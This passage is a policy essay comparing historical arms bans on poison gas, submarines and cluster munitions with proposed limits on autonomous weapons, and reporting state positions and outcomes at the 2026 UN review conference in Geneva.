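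The early ban on poison gas had a narrower loophole. In 1899 the European powers banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. Germany argued, correctly, that the rule covered only projectiles. But it had already fired thousands of shells filled with chemical irritants, with no effect, so the loophole looks more like an excuse for using cylinders than a reason. Britain copied the cylinders within months, and both sides soon switched to gas shells.

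A ban on weapons that act "without human intervention" could have a similar loophole, because a state might get around it by adding a person who presses a button but makes no decisions.

The limit on gas succeeded in the Second World War, when the main powers had large stocks but hardly used them in battle. Scharre and Lamberth give two reasons: armies had learned that gas brought retaliation without deciding battles, and "no gas" was a simple line that everyone understood. A ban on autonomous weapons would be as simple to state, but violations would be harder to recognise. Soldiers know when the enemy has used gas, but they may not know whether a person or a program aimed a drone at them. If Scharre and Lamberth are right that fear of retaliation keeps wartime limits in place, this is a serious weakness, because a country can't retaliate for a violation it hasn't recognised.

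### Acting before armies rely on a weapon

Lamberth and Scharre argue that states may find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces depend on it. They cite early bans on blinding lasers, on changing the environment as a method of war, and on nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed. Most of these bans required the parties to give up little, so their success may be due less to timing than it appears.

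Governments rejected a ban on submarines twice, first when they knew too little about the weapon to give it up and later when some of them valued it too much. Russia proposed a ban in 1899, when many delegates thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts, and the conference voted it down. Britain proposed another at Washington in 1921–22, after submarines had sunk much of its shipping, and France and others refused. Autonomous weapons may be reaching the later stage, since armies in Ukraine and Gaza already use AI-assisted weapons under human control.

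### The UN talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that contains rules on mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to prevent negotiations on new rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

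An expert group then met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. On 4 September 2026 it agreed on elements of a possible agreement, including a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, and measures on accountability. Governments discussed the result at a preparatory meeting the following week. According to an automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, both the United States and France said the group still had to work out how states should review weapons they modify, so the experts had not settled how to deal with software updates.

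The transcript and press reports from November give these positions:

| Country | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own form of human control |
| United States | Opposes binding rules and proposed five years of work on voluntary guidelines |
| Israel | Opposes binding rules |
| China | Supports developing rules, on terms that all parties accept |
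| India | Wants more discussion and no stigma on the technology |
| Britain | Wants a new mandate that keeps the consensus |
| France | Is willing to negotiate, but would accept a mandate that everyone can support |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Proposed starting negotiations |

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding agreement, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia held up the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end. Early on 21 November the parties agreed to spend two more years working on an agreement. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may recommend a binding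 protocol, but the parties have not committed to one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

Whether rules are legally binding may matter less than both sides of the debate suggest. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has had little effect on whether states keep arms agreements, especially in war. They acknowledge that courts and parliaments in democracies can make a government slower to break a treaty after its enemy has done so.

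### A treaty among willing states

Tefera and colleagues propose negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the consensus system, as a group of states did in 2007 to ban cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets. Those states agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. The resulting convention has 111 signatories. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Tefera and colleagues accept that a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind the largest military powers at first, but they expect its standards to spread and to damage the reputation of states that ignore them.

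Russia calls separate talks counterproductive, and India and South Korea fear they would produce competing sets of rules. South Africa shares this fear even though it wants negotiations to begin. Russia's and India's objections are less persuasive than South Africa's because both countries have used the consensus rule to slow the existing talks.

A greater difficulty is that the cluster munitions treaty limits an object. Its members can destroy their stocks and report that they have done so, and unexploded bomblets show that somebody has used the weapon. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons might have no separate stock to destroy, and the wreckage of a drone may not show who or what chose its target. Shaming a government works only if others can tell what it did. Members could keep sealed records of their attacks to make their conduct easier to check, but countries outside the treaty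 would have no duty to do the same.
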